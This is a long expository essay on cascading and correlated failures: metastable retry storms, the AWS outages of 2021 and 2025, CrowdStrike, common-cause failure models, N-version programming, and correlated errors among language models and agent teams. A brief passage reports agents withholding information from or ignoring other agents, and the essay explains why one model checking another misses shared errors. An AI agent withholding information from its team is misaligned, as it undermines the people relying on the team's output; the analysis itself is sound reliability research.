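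Few companies could afford to stay below it. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the company can serve 3,000. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database and time out, and the cache can't refill because no answers come back. To stay safe, the company would have to turn away nine tenths of the traffic or buy ten times the database capacity. In *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, Charapko accepts that large systems will run in the vulnerable range, because the spare capacity would cost too much, and recommends making triggers rarer and protecting the weakest components. Power companies seem to make a similar trade-off between safety and cost.

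### How often it happens

Bronson and colleagues drew on their experience at Facebook and gave no count of metastable failures. Huang and colleagues (2022) looked for cases elsewhere, searching over 600 public incident reports and finding 21. They also studied a case from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 cases at 11 organizations. These included at least four of the 15 major AWS outages of the preceding decade.

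Retries kept the overload going in more than half of the incidents. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors or undiscovered bugs. About 35% of the incidents involved a surge in load, and 45% had more than one trigger. The longest outage lasted over three days. In more than half of the incidents, engineers recovered by shedding load (deliberately refusing or slowing requests). They often had to guess how much to shed, and some restarted servers as well.

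The count depends on judgment, because many reports were too vague to show whether an overload sustained itself, and Huang and colleagues marked several cases as only plausible. Companies also tend to publish reports about their worst outages. So 21 in 600 is a poor estimate of how common these failures are among all faults, though four in 15 is decent evidence that they matter among severe ones.

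The overload at Twitter sustained itself without retries. During a load test on a busy day, requests queued up and filled the computers' memory. The software then spent more time on garbage collection, which clears unneeded data from memory. That slowed the requests, which lengthened the queue. Shedding load stopped the decline, but the service stayed below its target until engineers restarted it.

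An AWS outage on December 7, 2021 shows how hard such a loop can be to stop. An automatic expansion of one service set off a surge of connections that overwhelmed the devices between two of Amazon's networks. The delays led to retries, which caused more delays. AWS (2021) explains that its software was supposed to wait longer between tries, but a hidden bug prevented this. The congestion also cut off the engineers' monitoring data, so they couldn't fully see what was happening, like the operators in Ohio in 2003. The devices took almost seven hours to recover fully.

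Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, recommended the paper by Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated how new the idea was. Control engineers, hospital staff and operations researchers have long known about such failures. Software engineers, however, had used a different name for each and could not say in advance which systems were at risk.

### Predicting when a system will get stuck

A group at AWS and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems tried to make that prediction in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025). In their simulation, a server can answer 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Callers wait five seconds and then retry up to five times. A ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second fills the queue. If the queue can hold 150 requests, the server is still overloaded half an hour after the surge, even though new requests are arriving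 at only half its capacity. If the queue can hold only 35, the server recovers.

A server that handles 10 requests a second takes about 15 seconds to get through a queue of 150, and the last caller has given up long before then. With a queue of 35, the last request waits about 3.5 seconds and still gets a useful answer. The longer queue keeps the server always working on requests that nobody is waiting for, even though it looks like the slack that Perrow counted as protection against accidents.

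*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, October 2025) presents a mathematical model that describes a server by two numbers, the requests in its queue and the requests waiting to be retried. For every pair of numbers, the model gives the probability of each possible next step. These probabilities can be drawn as a map with arrows showing where the server is likely to drift. In most of the region where both numbers are low, the server tends to return to a short queue, but beyond a tipping point the queue tends to grow.

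In their main example, a server can handle 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Requests time out after nine seconds and are retried up to three times. Demand rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds and then returned to 9.5, but the queue still had not emptied 600 seconds later. Without retries, a queue of 100 would empty in 100/(10 − 9.5) = 200 seconds on average. Standard queueing theory has no metastable failures in this simple case, because a queue without retries either drains or grows forever. In the model with retries, the tipping point was a queue of about 65, and the expected recovery time rose steeply for queues slightly longer than that. The server recovered quickly when demand was held down to 8 requests a second.

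This gives operators an estimate of how much load to shed and for how long, which they did not have in the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied. The map takes milliseconds to draw, whereas a load test can take a day. But the model has to be adjusted to fit simulation data before its numbers are reliable. Isaacs and colleagues had simulated at most three dependent services. They found that three were enough to reproduce many real problems, but an online order depends on dozens.

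### Is overload the cause or the symptom?

All of these studies treat a metastable failure as a kind of overload. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (June 2026), Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues argue that overload is only a symptom and that the failure needs two ingredients. The first is a metastable fault, a loop of components in which each can disrupt the next by trying to stabilize itself. The second is bad scheduling, where the system keeps carrying out the disruptive actions before the calming ones have had time to work.

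In a retry storm, the callers and the server form the loop. A caller protects itself by sending its request again, which lengthens the server's queue. Because the server works through the queue in order, it stays busy but does much useless work, answering many old retries of requests it has already answered while new requests wait and time out.

This suggests keeping new requests and retries in separate queues and serving the new ones first, which breaks the loop, whereas shedding load treats only the symptom. In the model, separate queues can remove the failure without adding capacity or rejecting any requests. Lengthening the wait before each successive retry also works, but it delays callers.

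Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved that, within their model, a metastable failure can't happen without such a loop, though good scheduling can make a system with a loop safe. Designers can therefore look for possible failures by checking each pair of components to see whether either can disrupt the other, and then looking for cycles. This would help against the kind of interaction Perrow thought designers could never list, provided they include the right components. Few software designers would have included temperature, but it was part of the loop in one earlier incident. An air conditioner failed and a processor overheated. A temperature controller put the processor to sleep, a load balancer treated it as idle and sent it more work, and it overheated again.

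Their strongest new case comes from a large gaming platform. A manager program kept a minimum number of servers active and checked for regular signals from each. After several servers crashed, the rest became too busy to send their signals on time. The manager treated them as failed, put them to sleep and woke up replacements. Waking a server took longer than putting one to sleep, so most of the other servers were already asleep when the replacements became active, and the replacements were overloaded in turn. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones were working again. Delaying each sleep command until the pending replacements had woken up fixed the problem.

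The solar plants in Spain had failed in the same way, each disconnecting to protect itself and leaving more strain on the rest. In this case, overload still mattered because it made the servers miss their signals. But the case shows that the failure can look like oscillation instead of steady congestion, so an operator who watched only for congestion could miss it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues tested their fix on a model of the incident, and nobody has yet shown that it works on the full code of a large system. Until someone does, the older account is probably more useful during an outage, and the newer one when designing a system.

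### The AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of October 19, 2025, a fault in one database service at AWS's data centers in Northern Virginia started an outage that lasted over fourteen hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account, though it is the company's own.

The database, DynamoDB, runs on a large and changing set of machines. Other programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which works like an address book. A program called the Planner regularly wrote a new plan of which addresses to list. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They ran independently in three separate groups of data centers, so that the loss of one group would not stop the updates. The outage began with an unlucky sequence involving two of them, here called A and B:

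1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and Enactor B quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. Enactor B then started a clean-up to delete plans that were far out of date. At the same time, Enactor A reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had made its check too long ago for the check to stop it.
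4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. This erased every address in the record.

The deletion left the database running, but clients could no longer look up its address. It also stopped every Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the system by hand.

The race could not have happened with a single Enactor. AWS had three to guard against losing one, and the extra copies did protect against that. But all three wrote to the same record, so the system was still centralized in the sense that Buterin applied to blockchains, and the copies could write conflicting data to it. Each step was reasonable by itself, which makes the failure a good candidate for one of Perrow's normal accidents.

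| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The address record goes blank, and programs can no longer connect to DynamoDB |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers trace the problem to the record |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the record |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit new work and begin restarting the overloaded server managers |
| 5:28 a.m. | The managers are back in touch with all their servers, and a backlog of network settings starts to move |
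| 10:36 a.m. | New virtual machines get their network settings at normal speed |
| 1:50 p.m. | The virtual machine service recovers fully |
| 2:20 p.m. | The last of the main disruptions ends |

The original fault lasted about two and a half hours. EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, caused most of the remaining twelve hours of disruption. Manager programs in EC2 check on each physical server every few minutes and hold a "lease" on it, which lets them start new virtual machines there. The checks needed DynamoDB, so while it was unreachable, leases across Northern Virginia slowly expired.

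When the database came back, the managers tried to renew the leases. There were so many that renewals timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it closely fits the definition of a metastable failure, with the database's return as the trigger. Engineers had no established procedure for it and were afraid of making things worse. They got the system working again by limiting new work and restarting the managers, which emptied their queues.

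Hours of delayed network changes then created another backlog in the program that distributes network settings to new virtual machines, so machines started without working connections. Health checks wrongly classified these machines as broken, and an automatic failover responded by removing healthy capacity from some customers' websites. Engineers had to limit requests through much of the morning and removed the last limits in the early afternoon.

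Virtual machines that were already running kept working, so customers who needed neither new ones nor the database could carry on. Customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still reach them. But some services depended on other regions in ways customers had little reason to expect. For about an hour and a half, some users of Redshift, a data analysis service, could not log in anywhere in the world, because a defect made every region rely on a login service in Northern Virginia.

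The customer support site moved to another region as planned, and it could bypass a certain account system if that system failed to respond. Instead, the system responded with wrong information, and the site locked out legitimate customers. The calculation for fallbacks assumes that a failed service is recognizably down, but a service that gives wrong answers may never trigger its fallback.

AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also promised to test how the lease managers recover and to limit incoming work according to the length of the queue. The last two changes may matter more than the first, because a different fault could also have let the leases expire.

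### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large American organizations had outages within days of one another. JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble with their accounts, Microsoft's email went down, United Airlines delayed flights, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered its longest nationwide ground stop since September 11, 2001. Many people online suspected AI-assisted hacking or a single hidden cause.

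Most experts interviewed for *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) thought the outages were unrelated, and there was no evidence of hacking. Chase blamed an internal bug. The FAA said a flood of network traffic had destabilized old equipment. Microsoft blamed a months-old bug, extra traffic and reduced capacity. Downdetector, a site that collects complaints, received nearly six million US reports in a week, the most in a year, but it recorded only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. If major outages occur independently at that typical rate, about one week in nine will have three or more.

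These explanations came within days of the events, mostly from the companies themselves, so later investigations may revise them. Separate outages can also have a common background. Organizations were hurrying to patch their software because AI had become so good at finding weaknesses in it, and engineers were using AI to write code faster than reviewers could check it. David Woods, an expert on system failures at Ohio State University, complained that companies were cutting tests and cross-checks to save time and money. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb doubted that AI-written code had contributed to the outages and saw them as a decades-old kind of cascading failure. Microsoft's account supports that view, since its servers were overwhelmed during recovery.

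## Why many similar parts can fail together

In a cascade, a failure spreads from one part to the next. Unconnected parts can also fail at the same moment if they share a weakness. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. At Three Mile Island, for example, closed valves made all the emergency pumps useless at once.

### The beta-factor model

As Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, nuclear engineers led the study of shared causes and published their first guideline on modeling them in 1975. The simplest method is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed share of each part's failures, written β, comes from causes that disable every copy at once, while the rest strike each copy independently. If a copy fails with probability *Q* when someone needs it, the chance that all *n* copies fail is approximately

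*P* = β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)^*n*.

Suppose a pump fails to start one time in a hundred, and 5% of those failures have a shared cause.

| Pumps | Chance that all fail if failures are independent | Chance that all fail if β is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2,000 |

The second pump makes a total failure about 17 times less likely, instead of 100 times. The third and fourth add almost nothing, because shared causes alone disable all the pumps one time in 2,000 (5% of 1%). To do better, engineers have to improve the pumps or make them less alike. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats parts as likely to fail together if they have similarities such as the same purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or surroundings.

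The model is crude. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* points out that it assumes a shared cause disables every copy, whereas a real flood might reach two pumps out of four. More detailed models give such partial failures their own probabilities. Estimating β is also hard because shared failures are rare.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

For software bugs, β is close to 100% when all the copies run the same program. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed a remedy called N-version programming. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If three programs each fail independently in one case in a thousand, the majority is wrong about three times in a million.

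*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. It notes that hardware can break this assumption, and mentions an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system.

Twenty-seven students at two American universities, working separately, each wrote a program to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million simulated cases and compared their results with those of a reference program.

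The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and on average a program failed on 0.07% of the million cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 cases, but they did so on 1,255. The gap was far wider for three or more programs failing together. Independence would predict less than one such case, but there were 704. Eight programs failed together on two cases.

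About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does on a computer with limited precision. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can form a straight line. The programs with shared faults came from both universities and included the one by the most experienced real-time programmer. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places. Testing may also remove one person's slips more easily than common mistakes, since the testers may make the common ones too.

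### Are separately written programs worth having?

Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist who helped develop N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had used students, a small problem and a casual process. They said a stricter process would have removed most of the shared faults.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had never tested whether their own programs failed independently. NASA had tested 20 programs written by a method close to the critics', and those did not fail independently either. Some of the critics' specifications were also so detailed that programmers had little room to write different programs. This seems to settle the narrow question, because the critics only conjectured about what a better process would achieve.

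But separate programs can be useful even if their failures aren't independent. In the 1986 experiment, a single program failed in 0.07% of cases on average, while groups of three that voted failed in 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed in only about 0.0001% of cases. In the NASA experiment, voting cut failures by a factor of about 30.

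Whether that is enough depends on how reliable a system needs to be. Aviation regulators expect a critical system on an airliner to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Testing one system for that long would take over 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can show that programs fail independently at this level, and that the other arguments for assuming independence are too weak. Voting can make a fairly reliable system more reliable, but nobody can use it to prove that a system is extremely reliable.

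The other objection was that three programs cost about three times as much as one, and the money might be better spent on testing. AI has made this objection much weaker. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry tests.

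The agents' programs did not fail independently either. Two or more failed on the same case 429 times in a million, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. One very bad program raised the expected number, which makes the result look milder than the students'. Among programs in the same language, shared failures were between 17 and 155 times as common as expected. Changing the language or the model often made no difference. In 81 of the 146 pairs of programs that used different languages and both had failures, the two failed on exactly the same cases. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contained them.

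Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this reduction came from outvoting the worst program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. Without that program, the average for one program would have been about 173. So voting was very good at removing one program's unusual errors, but much less effective against the mistake that many programs shared.

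### Voting among parts that give false answers

Three programs are enough to outvote a faulty one among them if a reliable device counts the votes. Agreement is harder when the parts must reach it by exchanging messages, because a faulty part may send the others conflicting messages. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that such a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* faulty ones.

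"The Byzantine Generals Problem" describes a commander who sends an order to lieutenants, where any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. With two lieutenants, a loyal one might hear "attack" from the commander while the other reports having heard "retreat". The loyal lieutenant cannot tell whether the commander gave two different orders or the other lieutenant is lying.

A third lieutenant solves this. The lieutenants tell one another what they heard, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal one has two true reports of the order and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and share the same three reports, so they all reach the same decision. Unforgeable signatures remove the need for the extra members, because a traitor can no longer misreport an order.

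By this rule, a hundred computers can tolerate 33 faulty ones, but the proof does not give the probability that 34 will be faulty. If all hundred run the same program, a single bug can make them all faulty, and the guarantee no longer holds. Splitting them evenly among three programs is not enough, because one program must then run on at least 34 computers. With four programs, each on 25 computers, the group can survive any bug that affects only one program. In effect, the rule applies to independent programs as well as to computers.

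### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and downloads new instructions for detecting attacks. In July 2024, a faulty update crashed millions of Windows devices around the world (The Hacker News, 2024). The update used 21 fields of information, but the software on the computers supplied only 20. CrowdStrike had a program to check such updates, but it let this one through (TechTarget, *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, 2024).

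The computers belonged to many organizations and did not crash one another, so disconnecting them from each other after the first crash would have saved none of them. A backup server did not help if it also ran Windows and had received the same update. Computers running Linux or macOS kept working because, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, they did not use the faulty file. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the company's Windows installations were back online by July 29.

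CrowdStrike's remedies included better checks and releasing updates in stages. If only 1% of computers receive a file on the first day, a fault that appears immediately can crash only that 1%. But the other 99% wait longer for the new protection, which leaves them exposed when the update is meant to stop an attack already under way.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Organizations can also share a way of making decisions. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is one in ten billion. If they all use the same model, the chance is one in ten. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) called this algorithmic monoculture. They showed that a shared algorithm can look like the best choice to each employer even when less accurate but independent judgments would leave everyone better off overall.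 Banks that all diversify into the same assets have a similar problem.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether several models trained on one dataset can avoid failing on the same people. That depends on the cause of the errors. If a model errs because of random choices during training, another training run may get the same person right. But if the data include nobody like that person, every model may fail, and only more data can help. For example, a group that makes up 1% of the population will be missing from a random sample of 100 people about 37% of the time, and from a sample of 200 about 13%.

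*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 language models. Each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants the model ranked highest. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.75^20, or 0.3%, would have got none. That comparison exaggerates the harm, because good employers would also have agreed to reject some applicants who were a poor fit for the job.

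### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues also measured directly how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 349 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on another leaderboard, it happened 60% of the time, compared with 33%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

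Random choice is a low bar, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would probably beat it too. But the cause of the overlap matters little to someone who uses one model to check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ),

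where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates on false claims. The correlation ρ is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they make exactly the same errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models are wrong 0.5% of the time if ρ is 0, but about 3.1% of the time if ρ is 0.4. The worst case is 5%, when the second model's errors are all among the first model's.

Choosing a checker from another model family may reduce shared errors only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models and inferred their verdicts from their internal activity. By one method, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. The accuracy of the two models also mattered, so a less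 accurate checker from another family might catch no more errors than one from the same family.

### How many forecasters ten copies are worth

Averaging many forecasts works because independent errors partly cancel out. Suppose *N* forecasters have errors with the same variance σ² (a measure of their typical size), and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error adds up *N* terms of σ² and *N*(*N* − 1) terms of ρσ², all divided by *N*²:

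( *N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ² ) / *N*² = σ² × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*.

For *M* independent forecasters the variance would be σ²/*M*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters,

*M* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

As *N* grows, this approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Correlation ρ | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters | Upper limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
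| 0 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The limit resembles the one in the beta-factor model. Extra copies cancel out the separate errors but leave the shared error untouched.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), Begin, Gho and colleagues had copies of a small language model bet against one another on the answers to questions. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. One copy alone was right 70% of the time, and markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were right 66% to 70% of the time.

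The traders could see the market price, which may have made their answers more alike. When Begin and colleagues ran models separately, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between models from different families. At 0.40, ten forecasters count for only as much as 2.2 independent ones. Giving each copy a different role, such as skeptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without clearly reducing accuracy. Making the answers more random also lowered the correlation, but too much randomness made them less accurate.

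### Larger models from different companies

Studies of larger models also find strong correlations between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%.

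*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Some of this correlation could come from mistakes in the answer key. When all three models correctly reject a wrong label, they are scored as making the same error. Randomly changing labels hardly affected the correlation among weaker models, but wrong labels would matter more for models that rarely err.

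Adding more independent judges helps only if they are accurate enough. Hossain and colleagues also combined six leading models with five weaker ones, which raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

The highest figures come from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the three models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions because some models may have seen the outcomes in training. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, almost the same as before.

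But the way Spiro measures error itself produces high correlations. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If two forecasters always answer close to 50%, both have an error near −0.5 when an event happens and near +0.5 when it does not, so their errors have a correlation near 1 even if the small differences between their forecasts are random. Spiro's figures are therefore not comparable with those of Begin or Kohli, who recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong.

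### Why models err alike

One likely reason is that models learn from much of the same text. Begin and colleagues blame a later stage of training, preference optimization, which teaches a model to give answers that people prefer. They found that the correlation between copies of the same model rose after this stage, from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one.

Hossain and colleagues doubt that preference training alone explains the overlap between leading models. When they trained three small models with a related method, the average correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The two results are compatible, because training could make copies of one model more alike without making different models more alike. A buyer who chooses different companies to get independent judgments still cannot reliably know in advance which models will differ.

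### What the average correlation leaves out

The effective number describes the error of an average but does not determine how often a majority will be right, because groups with the same correlation can fail in different patterns. The table shows two groups of three models (A, B and C), with each model answering four questions.

| Question | Models that are wrong in the first group | Models that are wrong in the second group |
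|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | none |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both groups, each model is wrong on two questions and any two models are wrong together on one, so the errors of any two models have zero correlation. Yet the majority is right on three questions in the first group and on only one in the second. All three models are wrong together once in the first group and never in the second.

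*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that the rate at which all models are wrong at once cannot be calculated from the correlations between pairs of models. That rate limits the accuracy of any system that has to pick one of the models' answers. Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2%), about 2.5 times as many as a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted. The count is small, so the true ratio is uncertain, but an engineer who relied on the average correlation would probably have underestimated how often all the models fail together.

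Most of these measurements come from questions with a single correct answer. Begin and colleagues used models much smaller than the leading ones and a question set built around popular misconceptions, which may have made shared errors more common. The models Spiro tested, and many of those Kim tested, are now old, but their age probably doesn't explain the correlations, since Hossain and colleagues found them in much newer models. The exact values may still not apply to agents doing long tasks. Agents with different information and different jobs may share fewer errors than models that answer the same question separately. But agents also send one another messages, which can spread one agent's mistake to the others.

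## How errors and rule-breaking spread through teams of AI agents

Copies of one model can make the same mistake without communicating. When agents work as a team, they also read one another's output, so the others can accept one agent's mistake as fact.

Cemri and colleagues (2025) drew up a taxonomy of the ways teams of AI agents fail, which many later papers use. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it covers 1,642 traces (step-by-step records of a team's work) from seven software frameworks and sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. *LumiMAS* (2025) lists some of these kinds, such as an agent withholding information another agent needs or ignoring another's contributions. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the three groups made up about 42%, 37% and 21% of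 failures in a smaller set of more than 200 traces.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two such failures in teams that estimated probabilities. In one team, the agents criticized one another's answers until a correct minority view disappeared. In the other, the agents worked in sequence, and later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents had found real evidence.

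Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough to prevent these failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their warning that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if the organization's structure is flawed. Perrow would have agreed. But Cemri and colleagues studied teams whose agents share a coordinator and a workspace, as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out. Agents with different owners have no shared conversation history to lose, but they have other problems, such as never discovering that another agent has the ability they need.

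### Five ways to arrange a team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. (This is a different group from the Kim and colleagues who simulated hiring.) They tested up to nine models on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair, in 260 configurations. Every arrangement had the same total computing budget, so the members of a team had to share the amount that a single agent could use alone.

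In the independent team, agents worked alone and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralized team, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. In the decentralized team, agents debated until they agreed. The hybrid team had a coordinator and some direct communication between agents.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Final error rate compared with one agent | Error growth in the traces |
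|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The last column measures how much extra work arose when coordination failed, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the text that agents produced while working. Its figure of about 17 for independent agents therefore does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The third column divides each arrangement's share of unsolved tasks by the single agent's share, for example 63.0/53.4 = 1.18 for independent agents. (The paper gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for this ratio, slightly higher than the average success rates imply.) By this measure, a team with a coordinator failed about as often as a single agent and much less often than the independent team.

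The figure of 17.2 also fits its definition poorly, because independent agents do not coordinate at all. It probably reflects mistakes that entered the joint output unchecked. A team that took a majority vote might have done much better, so the comparison is more about checking versus no checking than about central versus local control.

Counts of particular mistakes are more direct evidence that coordinators filter errors. Independent agents left out information established earlier in 24.1% of cases, compared with 11.2% for decentralized teams and 8.3% for centralized ones. Debate among equals, as in the decentralized teams, therefore gave much of the same protection as a coordinator. The hybrid team, which combined debate with a coordinator, had coordination failures more often, such as misread messages or two agents claiming the same job. These occurred in 12.4% of its cases, compared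 with 3.2% with debate alone and 1.8% with a coordinator alone.

The kind of task mattered far more than these averages suggest. In financial analysis, a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time. In a planning task from the video game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Making an item there takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent could see the recipe and the inventory at once, but a team might assign one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, then use its budget on messages about what they found.

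Kim and colleagues tried to predict success with a formula that combined the model's ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and several measures of coordination. On configurations left out of the fitting, the formula accounted for about 37% of the variation in success (*R*² = 0.373). The coordination measures added very little, since a simpler formula without them reached 0.360. Error growth in the traces had no statistically significant effect of its own. The full formula was better at ranking arrangements, and correctly identified the best one for 87% of the left-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice. This is useful to developers working on similar tasks, but only weakly supports any general law about coordinators.

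One of the more reliable results was that teams stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. Newer models solve well over that share in many kinds of work, so if the threshold holds for them, developers have less reason to build teams for such work.

### When an error grows

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, asked a narrower question about what happens after one agent accepts a false claim. They borrowed a model from the study of epidemics. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* accepts the claim in round *t*. Three quantities determine how it changes:

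- β is the probability that an agent accepts the claim in a given round after reading one other agent that accepts it.
- δ is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round, for example because it checks a source.
- *A* is a table of who reads whom. Its entry *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*, and 0 otherwise.

An agent escapes the claim only if every agent it reads fails to persuade it. If these attempts are independent, the chance of escaping them all is the product of the separate chances, so

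*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − Πⱼ(1 − β*a*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ(*t*))].

The first term covers agents that already held the claim and kept it, and the second covers those that newly accept it. While the claim is still rare, all the probabilities are small. Products of two small numbers are then negligible, and the equation simplifies to

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) ≈ (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + β Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ(*t*).

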